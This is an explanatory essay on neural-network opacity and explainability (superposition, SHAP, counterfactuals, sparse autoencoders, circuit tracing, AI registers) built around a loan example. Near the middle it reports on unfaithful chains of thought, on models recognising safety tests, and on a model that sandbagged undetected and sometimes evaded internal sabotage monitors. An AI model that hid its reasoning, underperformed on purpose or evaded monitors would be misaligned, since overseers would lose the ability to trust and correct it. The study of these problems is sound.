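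The facts are harder to read from the activations when more than one is true. An applicant with a guarantor and a foreign salary produces activations of 0.5 and 0.87, and both facts come out at half strength. If all three facts are true, the directions cancel and both activations are zero, just as they would be if none were true. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), notes that no method of reading the layer can tell these two cases apart, because the information has been lost. Even when only one fact is true, the first unit alone may not identify it. An activation of −0.5 could mean a foreign salary or a recent move, and only the other unit shows which.

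Training can still favour this arrangement, because rare features seldom occur together. Shi and colleagues work through the simplest case, in which two features share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions. Suppose each feature is independently present with probability p. If the network stores one feature and ignores the other, its average squared error is p. If it stores both, errors arise only when both are present, and the average is 2p². For features that each occur in 1% of cases, sharing reduces the error fiftyfold, from 0.01 to 0.0002. The advantage disappears once each feature is present half the time.

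The saving makes the features harder to find. In this example, a weighted sum of the activations can never account for more than half of a feature's variation, however rare the features are. Only a nonlinear step such as ReLU recovers the features properly. A test that relies on a weighted sum can therefore make a feature look weak when the network represents it almost perfectly.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four as two opposed pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU step never stored more features than they had dimensions. In another experiment, 40 neurons had to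 compute the absolute values of 100 features. When the features were common, each neuron worked on a single one, but when they were rare enough, every neuron worked on many. Superposition can therefore affect computation as well as storage.

Neurons that respond to several unrelated things also make a network's weights harder to interpret. Elhage and colleagues observe that a weight can usually be understood only if the two things it connects can be understood. An engineer can learn something about how a network recognises cars from a large weight between a curve detector and a wheel detector, but very little from a large weight between two neurons that each respond to several unrelated things.

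It is less certain how much of this carries over to the networks that companies use. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what to generalise from their toy models. In support of their account, they mention an image-recognition network, InceptionV1, in which the share of polysemantic neurons grows from the early layers to the later ones. Their account would predict this growth, because later layers detect more specific and therefore rarer things. Many of the early neurons in that network have a clear meaning, such as detecting a curve.

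A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Two features can lie at right angles to each other but be rotated 45 degrees from the neurons, so that each neuron responds to both features even though they do not interfere. Shi and colleagues also describe work by Lecomte and colleagues in which neurons became polysemantic because the random starting weights had put several features on the same neuron, even though the network had enough neurons to represent the features separately. Nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes in a trained network.

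Researchers often name a neuron by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly, which is another reason to distrust neat labels. Shi and colleagues cite a study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, who found coherent-looking patterns among such inputs about as often for randomly chosen directions as for real neurons. Whichever explanation of polysemantic neurons is right, an auditor can't reliably tell what the network represents from a single neuron.

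### Søgaard's two kinds of opacity

Superposition concerns what the parts of a network represent. Søgaard doubts that this is the real source of opacity, and he distinguishes two kinds. A network is *inference-opaque* if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is *training-opaque* if they cannot say how its parameters (here, its weights) resulted from its training data. He then asks which of five common properties of deep networks, each of which someone has blamed for their opacity, would be enough to produce either kind.

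| Property | What it means | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | there are overwhelmingly many parameters | yes | no |
| Continuity | the network computes with continuous values, not discrete symbols | no | no |
| Nonlinearity | the output is not just a weighted sum of the inputs | no | no |
| Instrumentality | the parameters have no defined meaning | no | no |
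| Incrementality | training updates the parameters batch by batch, in a particular order | no | yes, unless every order is guaranteed to give the same result |

He tests each property by adding it to a small model that everyone regards as transparent and seeing whether the model becomes opaque. A small decision tree stays clear if it uses continuous values such as height and age, so continuity is not enough. Nonlinearity is not enough either, since a decision tree is already nonlinear, and ReLU works much like a simple income tax, which takes nothing below a threshold and a fixed share above it. On instrumentality, he points out that people readily combine variables, as when a physicist uses mass as shorthand for volume times density. But no one can follow a decision tree with millions of nested conditions, so size is enough for inference-opacity. It is not enough for training-opacity, because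 each number in even a huge tree can be a simple statistic of the data that anyone could recompute.

Because neural networks learn incrementally, the order of the training data can affect their final weights. Two copies of a network with the same starting weights, trained on the same data in a different order, can end up with different weights, shaped by different cases. Developers rarely record the order, and without that record no one can trace which cases shaped the weights. Even a network with only two weights is then training-opaque, although anyone can see how it decides.

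Søgaard argues that deep networks don't always have all these properties at once, since some networks have no nonlinear functions and some use only binary weights. He reports finding no small model that is inference-opaque, and proposes as a "bold empirical hypothesis" that there are none. He admits that he cannot prove that size is the only cause of this opacity.

The lender's two-unit network partly supports Søgaard's view. An auditor who had misread the weights could correct the mistake with a few lines of school algebra and then say exactly why the lender refused the applicant: four times her income minus three times her debt came to 0.2, and she needed 0.3. But if nobody kept the training records, he could not say how the 0.5 in the second unit came about. The network is therefore transparent in the first of Søgaard's senses and opaque in the second, as he would predict.

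His treatment of instrumentality is less convincing. Mass is a useful shorthand because it has a meaning of its own and appears in many laws of physics, so a student can learn it once and stop thinking about volume and density. The second unit computes debt minus income plus half of time in job, and there is nothing to learn about that quantity except its formula. This hardly matters in a network with two units, because the reader can remember the formula. But nobody can remember millions of formulas, so meaningful parts would be the main way to understand a network of that size. His test adds one property at a time to a small model, so it cannot detect a property that is harmless there but makes a large model much harder to understand.

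### Parts with a meaning and parts without

XCON was hard to maintain, but its maintainers could open any one rule and see which components it concerned. Each part of a symbolic system has a meaning that somebody gave it, and the system becomes opaque when it grows too large for people to understand as a whole. The parts of a neural network usually have no assigned meaning. Some acquire one during training, as the curve detectors did, but researchers have to discover that meaning and then show that they have described it correctly.

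Rewriting a network as rules does not remove this difference. Søgaard mentions a result that networks can generally be translated into decision trees, and the lender's network is easy to translate. If both 2i − d + t and d − i + 0.5t are above zero, the score is 4i − 3d. If only the first is above zero, the score is 2i − d + t. If only the second is, the score is 2i − 2d − t. These rules are explicit, complete and short, but the applicant cannot argue with the condition "debt minus income plus half of time in job is above zero" as she could with a debt limit of 0.5. No one at the lender believes that this quantity should separate borrowers, and no one could defend it if she asked.

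An engineer who suspects that the rule-based system is unfair to people who have just changed jobs can search it for every rule that uses time in job, then work out how those rules interact. In a large network, nearly every unit in the first layer may use time in job, and all later layers depend on the first. She first has to find out which combinations of activations, if any, represent being new in a job. Researchers have developed methods for recovering such features, but until she has done this, only the network's inputs and output score have an agreed meaning.

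## How far can a neural network's decision be explained today?

A lender can partly explain a refusal without giving a meaning to any hidden unit, because it can run the network on whatever inputs it chooses and compare the scores. Many tools use this method to produce post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of a decision that a separate method generates afterward. Other researchers look for meaning in the activations or study the reasoning that a language model writes down, and some argue that nobody should use an opaque network for decisions such as lending. People can now explain a good deal about the decisions of a model with a few meaningful inputs, like the lender's, but only parts of some decisions made by a large language model.

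### Dividing the score among the inputs

Feature attribution methods give each input a number for its share in a single result. "Feature" here means an input, such as income, not a direction inside the network. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, one of the best known of these methods. It adapts a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's earnings among its members. The members join one at a time, and each gets credit for how much the earnings rise when they join. Because this amount can depend on who joined earlier, Shapley averaged it over every possible order.

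To apply the rule to a loan, the lender picks a reference applicant and switches the inputs, one at a time, from the reference values to the applicant's. The share of input j is

φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out j. The term v(S) is the network's score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the others have the reference values. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before j.

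Suppose the reference is someone the lender approved, with an income of 0.7, a debt of 0.3, a time in job of 0.6 and a score of 1.7. The applicant's score of 0.2 is 1.5 lower. Three inputs can change in six orders:

| Order of switching | Income | Debt | Time in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| income, debt, time | −0.6 | −0.9 | 0 |
| income, time, debt | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| debt, income, time | −0.8 | −0.7 | 0 |
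| debt, time, income | −0.8 | −0.7 | 0 |
| time, income, debt | −0.4 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| time, debt, income | −0.8 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| **Average** | **−0.667** | **−0.667** | **−0.167** |

Income and debt each contribute 0.667 to the fall, and time in job contributes 0.167. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up one number per input, only this division has a certain set of desirable properties, including that the contributions add up to the whole fall.

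Calculating exact Shapley values requires a score for every combination of switched and unswitched inputs. Three inputs have eight combinations, but twenty have more than a million. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) points out that the exact calculation is NP-hard, and that SHAP approximates the values by assuming that the inputs are independent and the model is linear. Neither assumption suits a lender, because applicants' incomes and debts are usually related and the lender presumably chose a network because a linear model was too simple.

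The result also depends on the reference. If the lender compares the applicant with another person it approved, whose income, debt and time in job were all 0.6, the scores differ by 0.4, and all of that difference is attributed to income. None is attributed to her debt, which equals his, or to her time in the job, although it is much shorter than his. Both sets of numbers are correct, but each explains why she scored lower than a person the lender chose, which is only part of why the lender refused her.

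### What would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation does not need a reference applicant. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 but would have granted it if they had earned £45,000 and everything else had stayed the same.

Near the applicant's figures, the network's score is four times income minus three times debt. She would have reached the required 0.3 with a debt just under 0.567 instead of 0.6, or with an income of 0.525 instead of 0.5. No change in her time in the job would have helped. She can also use this explanation to check the decision. If she earns 0.53 and the lender recorded 0.5, she knows that the error is why she was refused the loan.

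For networks too large for algebra, Wachter and colleagues search by computer, with a procedure that resembles training in reverse. Training keeps the data fixed and adjusts the weights, whereas the search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the inputs. It looks for inputs x′ that make this sum as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the network's score for the new inputs, y′ is the score the person wants, and d measures how far the new inputs are from the real ones, x. The computer raises λ step by step, which gives more weight to reaching y′, until the score is close enough. The search can settle on a change that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, so the computer repeats it from several random starting points. Even this doesn't guarantee the smallest change, because finding it is one of the NP-complete problems for networks.

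Which counterfactual is closest depends heavily on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each input by how much that input typically varies among people and adding the results, which tends to favour explanations that change few inputs. Suppose incomes typically vary by 0.1 and debts by 0.2. Raising the applicant's income by 0.025 then counts as 0.25, and lowering her debt by 0.033 counts as about 0.17, so lowering her debt is the closer alternative. If both typically vary by the same amount, raising her income is closer. A lender that sends her a single counterfactual has chosen the distance measure for her, and Wachter and colleagues think that several varied counterfactuals will often be more useful.

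They tried the method on a network with 941 weights that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. The first results included impossible values, such as a race of −1 where the data used 0 for white and 1 for black. After they restricted race to 0 and 1 and adjusted the distance measure, the method found that one black student's predicted grade would have been average if he had been white and had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam. This is evidence that his predicted grade depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race had no effect, because it may be only one of several ways to reach the same result.

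A counterfactual also treats the inputs as if people could change them separately. An applicant with an income of 0.1, no debt and a time in job of 0.05 scores 0.25. An income of 0.125 would raise her score to exactly 0.3, but if she gets it by changing jobs, her time in job falls to zero and her score is 0.25 again. Wachter and colleagues accept this limitation because a model of how the inputs cause one another would be hard to build and harder to explain to the public. The advice also holds only until the lender retrains the network or moves its threshold.

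The method works less well for images. The smallest change that makes a network classify an image differently is often a set of scattered alterations that no one can see, so a viewer can't learn from them why the network gave its first answer. Researchers who attack image-recognition systems look for such changes.

### When explanations disagree

The two methods disagree about the applicant's time in the job. The Shapley calculation attributes a 0.167 reduction in her score to it, while the counterfactual shows that no amount of extra time would have helped. Time in job affects the score for some combinations of income and debt, but not for hers. The Shapley calculation includes some of those other combinations as it replaces the reference applicant's values with hers, so it attributes part of the reduction to time in job. Both results are correct by their method's own definition, but an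 applicant who read the Shapley figures as advice would stay in her job for another year and get the same score.

Attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who used these methods. Of the 25, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One had seen two explanations of the same loan decision, one indicating that a bankruptcy favoured refusal and the other that it favoured approval.

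Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on several kinds of model and data. The methods disagreed more on the German loan data, which has twenty inputs per applicant, than on the COMPAS data, which has seven per defendant, and more on text than on either. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the most important words. In a separate study of how data scientists settle such conflicts, 86% of the answers showed them either falling back on arbitrary rules, such as a favourite method, or not knowing what to do.

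Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they may answer different questions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives a stronger reason for caution. It considers methods in which the shares add up to the difference from the reference score and, if a model just adds up separate functions of the inputs, each input's share depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another popular method, have both properties. The paper proves that, for reasonably complex networks, someone who sees only such an attribution cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing at predicting whether raising an input would raise or lower the score.

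The proof works because these attributions depend on the network's behaviour near the reference as well as near the applicant. Two networks can therefore give the same attribution even though extra income raises the score in one and lowers it in the other. The theorem concerns the worst case, and the attributions might be more reliable on real networks. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and used SHAP and Integrated Gradients to predict the effect of changing an input. Both methods did little better than chance. Simpler methods, which measure only how the score responds to small changes, did better on some tabular datasets but were also close to chance on images.

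Their remedy is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then query the model repeatedly. The lender can run the applicant's case with her time in the job set to 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The model will return 0.2 all eleven times, which shows that a longer time in the job would not have helped. Varying a single input this way takes little computation, however large the network is.

A more recent preprint, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), deals with inputs that rise and fall together. If applicants with high incomes nearly always have high savings, one of two equally accurate models may rely mainly on income and the other mainly on savings. The preprint proves that a ranking of the two inputs cannot stay the same when the lender retrains and also be faithful to both models, unless it leaves their order open. It also suggests that a lender should tell applicants when the order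 of its reasons is unstable.

Developers can train a model so that explanation methods disagree less about its decisions, and *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes treating the amount of disagreement as adjustable. A lender would then avoid sending an applicant two letters with conflicting explanations. But the methods can agree and still be wrong about what the applicant should change, so the lender would still need to rerun her case with those changes.

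### Features inside the network

Attributions and counterfactuals need inputs that mean something to the reader. A language model's inputs are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a list of how much each of a thousand tokens contributed to the output explains very little. Researchers therefore also try to recover the concepts that a network uses between its input and its output. They first have to separate these concepts, because a large network seems to use the same units for many of them.

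A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to reproduce the activations of one layer of the original network accurately while keeping nearly all of its own units at zero. It usually has many more units than that layer. In the earlier example, a layer stored three rare facts about applicants in two activations. An ideal autoencoder would have three units, one for each fact, and the activations −0.5 and 0.87 would switch on only the unit for a foreign salary. Researchers then label each unit based on inputs that activate it.

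Nobody has a list of the network's real concepts, so it is hard to test whether the units match them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided this problem by generating artificial data from features they had chosen. Their results indicate that an autoencoder can reproduce much of a layer's activity using the wrong features. In the paper's conference version, three of the four leading designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features.

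Autoencoders have also disappointed in practical tests. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported using them to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that differed from the training examples. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are weighted sums of the activations that researchers fit to labelled examples, and the team gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that simple methods matched autoencoders on several other tasks, though it does not rule out other uses. However, a probe can only find a concept that somebody has thought to look for, so auditors who do not know what a model relies on still have a reason to want an autoencoder that works.

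Explaining a decision requires knowing how the network's concepts interact, as well as what they are. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied these interactions in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller language models, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using a method described in their companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. They first train a replacement model, in which 30 million features stand in for many of the original neurons. These features are related to those of an autoencoder and are easier to interpret than the neurons. For a given prompt, they draw an attribution graph showing which features were active and how strongly each influenced the others and the answer. They then remove the weak connections and manually group similar features.

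In one example, Lindsey and colleagues prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had a path from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin, alongside a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. To check this against the real model, they suppressed its Texas features and activated features for California. The model then answered "Sacramento". Changing the supposed cause and observing the effect gives much better evidence than a plausible label.

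The method often fails, though. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful ones captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The replacement model does not reproduce the original exactly, so each graph contains uninterpretable error nodes that represent the difference. The graphs also don't explain how the model moves information between words, which for some prompts is what needs explaining. If a lender used a language model to assess written applications and the same success rate held, specialists could give a useful partial explanation for about one in four of its refusals.

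*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic's researchers in July 2026, introduces the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's activations into words the model is disposed to produce, now or later. To build the lens, the researchers measure how a small change in a layer's activations alters the later output, and average this over a thousand prompts. The averaging is meant to separate concepts the model could put into words from those that only affect the next word in one context. When applied to a new activation, the lens gives a ranked list of words.

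Some of these words appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When a model had to count to five, the list included "halfway" and "done". For a model that developers had trained to write malicious code, it included "secretly" and "trick". In some safety tests, the words "fake" and "fictional" showed that the model had recognised the situation as a test, and removing those representations could bring out new harmful behaviour. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares what the lens captures to thoughts people can report, such as a plan to go shopping, rather than to unconscious processes such as controlling their posture.

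As the comparison suggests, most of the processing lies outside this set of representations. When developers suppress these representations, the model can still write fluently and make many inferences automatically, but it struggles with more complex reasoning. The basic form of the lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. If the lens showed the word "unreliable" while a model was reading the applicant's file, an auditor would have a reason to investigate but would not yet know what had prompted the word or whether it had affected the decision.

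### What a model writes about its own reasoning

A language model can also give reasons for its decision in words. Many current models write a chain of thought, a step-by-step text, before they answer. If the lender's system wrote that the applicant's debt was too high for her income, anyone could understand it, but that might not be the real reason. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method children learn at school, adding the units and carrying the one. Their graph showed that it had estimated the total and worked out the last digit in parallel.

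Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic devised a test for such cases in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave a model a multiple-choice question, then the same question with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. If the model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it, and they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old and the hints were artificial, so these percentages may not hold for current systems. But a lender could use the same test by changing only the postcode on an application, seeing whether the decision changes, and checking whether the stated reasons mention the postcode.

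Developers also rely on chains of thought to catch a model doing something it should not. Monitorability is the degree to which an observer can detect such behaviour from the text. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with its model GPT-6 Astra, that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has better control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. Gizmodo quotes a stronger phrase from the model's safety documentation, "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability".

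OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to hide, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. OpenAI found no sign of secret messages in ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That seems plausible, because a model that has to write down intermediate steps to solve a problem can't leave them out as easily. It is less reassuring for loan decisions, which a model could probably make without writing anything down.

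A design change may also have reduced how much of a model's reasoning can be read. Fortune (2026) describes reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", meaning it passes its internal state through the same layers several times before writing the next token. Part of its reasoning is then never put into words. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues objected that the first report had caused undue alarm, and said that OpenAI had limited the use of this design. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought. These would have to include better versions of the internal methods.

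A chain of thought is a claim about why the model refused the applicant, and someone has to test it before she can rely on it. The test is usually counterfactual. The lender changes the supposed reason and runs her application again.

### Using a model that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks much of this effort is misplaced. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it always matched the model, it could replace the model. She recommends models that people can inspect directly, such as short rule lists and scoring tables, and thinks these can be just as accurate when the inputs are meaningful. Her best-known example is a list of three rules using age, sex and number of previous offences. On data from Florida, it predicted who would be arrested again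 about as accurately as COMPAS, the program with 137 questions.

The lender could follow her advice by approving anyone for whom four times income minus three times debt is at least 0.3. The applicant would still score 0.2, but the lender could print the whole rule on the refusal letter. The applicant could then see why she was refused and work out every change that would have helped, without a reference applicant or a measure of distance. The rule sometimes disagrees with the network. Someone with an income of 0.15, a debt of 0.05 and no time in the job scores 0.45 by the rule and 0.25 by the network, so only the rule would approve the loan. The lender would have to check its repayment records to find out which better predicts who repays.

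Rudin's critics mostly dispute how often a simple model is good enough. Lundberg and Lee write that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets, and Krishna and colleagues give the same reason for the interest in post-hoc methods. These remarks are about machine learning in general, whereas Rudin's claim is strongest for tables with a modest number of meaningful columns, like most credit data. Her approach offers much less for text and images. Her group has built image networks that compare parts of a picture with examples from the training data, which shows a person which examples mattered, but a neural network still computes the similarity.

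People can also misuse a model they can read. Krishna and colleagues cite experiments by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which supposedly interpretable models could make people worse at noticing and correcting a model's mistakes. Wachter and colleagues cite a study by Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which choosing mainly inputs that people considered fair made the resulting algorithms slightly more racist and less accurate. These findings mean that a readable model still needs testing, but they aren't a reason to prefer a network, since a reader who can misjudge three rules can also misjudge an attribution.

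Rudin's argument seems convincing for the lender. Because its model has just three inputs, the lender should have to show that a network predicts repayment better before adopting one that makes refusals harder to explain. A company whose system reads letters, photographs or medical scans does not have the same choice.

Such a company may be able to keep part of its system readable by using a neuro-symbolic design, which combines neural networks with explicit rules, much as Lenat and Marcus proposed for language models and Cyc. How much opacity remains depends on what the network does. In AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind program from 2024 that solves olympiad problems, a language model suggests points and lines to add to a diagram, and a symbolic program uses them to look for a proof. Nobody can say exactly why the network suggested a certain point, but this hardly matters, because anyone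 with the mathematical training can check the finished proof.

The network has more influence when it supplies the facts. Suppose it reads bank statements and employment contracts and decides whether an applicant's debt is high and whether her time in the job is short. A rule then refuses anyone for whom either is true. The trace shows which fact triggered the rule, but not how the network arrived at the fact. Emanuele Marconato and colleagues showed in 2023 that such a network can learn the wrong concepts and still produce the right decisions, a failure they call a reasoning shortcut. In one of their examples, a driving system confuses pedestrians with red lights, and the error goes unnoticed as long as both mean the car must stop.

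The lender's system could fail in the same way if its developers trained it only on final decisions. The network might swap the two facts, reporting a short time in the job when the debt is high and a high debt when the time in the job is short. Every refusal would still be correct, but every letter that named a single reason would name the wrong one. An applicant with a large debt and ten years in the same job would be told that she had not been there long enough. She could see that this was false if the letter gave the reason rather than just saying that she had failed to meet the criteria.

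## What is the case for disclosing where AI is used instead of explaining it?

A lender can tell applicants that it uses AI without understanding anything its network has learned. The notice is true and easy to give, and it would read much the same if the lender used a list of rules instead of a neural network. But it may not help applicants. In *The ethics of information transparency*, Turilli and Floridi (2009) argue that transparency is a "pro-ethical condition" rather than an ethical principle in itself. They mean that releasing information can help people act on an ethical principle or hinder them, depending on the information and the principle.

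Some disclosures, such as a new-email notification, have no ethical effect. But principles like accountability, safety and informed consent depend on information. Ford's recall of 13 million dangerous Firestone tyres in 2001, for example, could protect drivers only if they heard about the fault. Privacy and anonymity restrict the flow of information, and an organisation supports them by telling people what the restrictions are. Disclosure can also do harm. Easier access to medical records may help life-saving research but expose patients to fraud, and partial details about how a company handles personal data can give its customers a false sense of security. Turilli and Floridi therefore reject both full disclosure and complete silence as general policies, and want organisations to decide case by case.

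Beyond a notice of this kind, Turilli and Floridi want organisations to disclose how they produced their information. An outsider cannot judge a set of financial statements, for example, without knowing how the accountants collected and interpreted the figures. When software does part of the work, the disclosure should include the principles its designers built into it. Turilli had proposed writing such principles into a program as preconditions, which must hold before the program can carry out an operation. A lender might, for instance, stop its system from scoring any file that records the applicant's nationality. An engineer can apply a condition like that to a neural network as easily as to a set of rules, but it only controls the input, so the network could still treat applicants of one nationality worse based on their postcodes.

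### The first city registers

An AI register is a public list describing the AI systems an organisation uses. Helsinki and Amsterdam launched the first city registers on 28 September 2020. Helsinki's had five entries, mainly for chatbots that answer residents' questions. Amsterdam's had three entries, for a system that checks parked cars, one that sends complaints about public spaces to the right department, and one that estimates how likely it is that someone is illegally letting a home to tourists. The cities set out where and how they used each system, which data had trained it, how they had assessed it for bias and other risks, and who was responsible. Residents could send in comments.

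The two cities had far more AI than this. In *Public AI Registers*, a white paper for the launch, Haataja, van de Fliert and Rautio (2020) put the number of AI projects under way there at more than thirty. They described a register as a foundation for dealing with harmful algorithms but "not a solution in itself". Their template for an entry includes a section on explainability. If a system is highly automated and significantly affects individuals, they want people to be able to get the reasons for a specific outcome, either in the register or by other means.

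Floridi (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Public Service*, welcomed the registers within a month. He liked that the cities presented AI as ordinary technology for jobs such as parking control, which they could govern with their existing rules for public services. He thought other cities could copy the idea and learn from one another which systems work well, for what and for whom. He also thought openness creates a culture in which people can watch AI services and so influence how the services behave. He wrote that "it does not matter whether anyone actually will check the registers," because the chance that someone is watching is enough to improve decisions about what to do with AI in the first place.

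### The argument in five steps

These ideas suggest a case for disclosing the use of AI instead of explaining its decisions:

1. Much of the worry about opacity is really about hidden use. People do not know that an organisation uses AI, or what for.
2. An organisation can disclose its use of any AI system, symbolic or neural.
3. People who know about a use can avoid it, object to it or demand scrutiny, and organisations that may be watched take more care.
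4. An explanation of how the system reached its decision is often unavailable or unnecessary.
5. Disclosure of use is therefore enough.

This argument is a reconstruction, and Floridi does not draw its conclusion. He says that openness may not be enough to build trust, which also requires accountability, and that residents should help plan and design AI services as well as comment on finished ones. Two years earlier, in a passage that Robbins quotes, he and several colleagues had called for people to be able to get "a factual, direct, and clear explanation" of socially significant decisions. But an organisation that lists its systems and explains none of their decisions is in effect relying on something like this argument, so the argument deserves to be tested.

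Even if much of the worry about AI is about hidden use, and explanations are often unnecessary, some worries will remain after disclosure and people will sometimes need an explanation. Disclosure can replace explanation only if the remaining worries all arise where nobody needs one. That may be true of a library's book recommendations, but it seems false of a refused loan, since the applicant will have further questions once she learns that a network scored her.

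### How much of the worry is about hidden use

The applicant's situation partly supports the first step. Until someone tells her that a system is scoring her form, she cannot ask what data it uses, correct mistakes in that data or look for a lender that works differently. Every other remedy depends on her, or someone acting for her, knowing that the system is being used.

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for people who might be committing welfare fraud. In 2020 a coalition of civil rights groups, a trade union and two well-known writers won a court case over the system. *Dutch Comfort* (Cath and Jansen, 2021) recounts that the judge found its use violated international human rights standards. The coalition could sue because it knew that SyRI existed, even though the government had revealed little about how it worked. This is some evidence for the value of disclosing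 use. But the secrecy about SyRI's workings was a crucial part of the case, so knowing about its use had not removed the worry.

A second Dutch scandal fits the first step less well. The tax authority used a learning algorithm to help assess claims for childcare benefits, and it disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Thousands of families were falsely accused of fraud, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021. Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022) write in *Reclaiming transparency* that officials told parents who tried to challenge the system that they could not access the algorithm's inputs, and reportedly justified decisions "because the algorithm said so". Parents who heard that answer knew an algorithm had been used, but this did not help them, because they needed to know what had counted against them and whether it was true.

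### What a register can leave out

The second step is correct as a technical claim. Nothing in a neural network prevents its owner from saying that it exists, and a city could describe a chatbot and a rule base of XCON's size on the same form. It is much less certain that organisations will disclose their systems.

Cath and Jansen, who did fieldwork in the Netherlands, object that the 2020 registers left out the most harmful uses of AI. The registers contained nothing on law enforcement or welfare, and Amsterdam's covered only systems housed by the municipality. It listed the city's parking scanners but not the commercial scanning vehicles on the same streets. Its entry on crowd monitoring did not mention that the police had tested facial recognition in the same places. Participation was voluntary. Between January and August 2021, the city removed two entries from the register's front page,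 including the crowd monitor, for reasons Cath and Jansen could not establish.

Floridi could reply that eight entries were only a start, and that the cities planned to list all their AI services eventually. Cath and Jansen doubted that the most sensitive systems would ever appear, but later registers are a better test of that forecast. They also call the entries largely uncontentious, which does not quite fit the system that estimated who was letting a home illegally. But their point about coverage does not depend on how any one entry is classified, because the people who ran the systems also decided what to list.

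A register can also leave systems out because of how it defines AI. Helsinki described AI as systems that observe their environment and process information to achieve their objectives "without guidance". Robodebt's averaging of incomes would hardly have met that definition, despite the harm it did. Amsterdam calls its list an algorithm register, a term broad enough to include simple arithmetic. A register limited to what the public currently calls AI would probably miss many older rule-based systems.

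Sometimes the organisation does not know enough to write a useful entry. Busuioc and colleagues cite the Netherlands Court of Auditors, which found that ministries had only limited knowledge of algorithms whose development and management they had outsourced. The responsible minister had no information about an algorithm's quality and referred the auditors to the supplier. Such a ministry can disclose that it uses the system and for what purpose, but it can only repeat what the supplier says about reliability.

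Cath and Jansen's more basic complaint is that registers help make AI seem normal. A city lists a system after deciding to use it, so the register doesn't address whether the city should use AI for that purpose. They call this "ethics theater", by analogy with airport-style security measures that reassure people without making them much safer. This seems partly unfair, because anyone who wants to argue that a city should give up a system first has to know that it has one. But if most of the entries are chatbots and parking scanners while fraud detection systems are left out, the register gives a misleading sample. By Turilli and Floridi's own account, partial information can create a false sense of security, so such a register would be worse than just incomplete.

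### What people can do once they know

The third step is that informed people can avoid a use of AI, object to it or demand scrutiny. Avoiding it requires an alternative. A borrower can try another lender if not all lenders use similar systems, but a resident of Amsterdam cannot have a different city check her car, and a family on benefits cannot choose another tax authority. Anyone can object, but it is hard to object effectively to a system when all one knows is that it exists.

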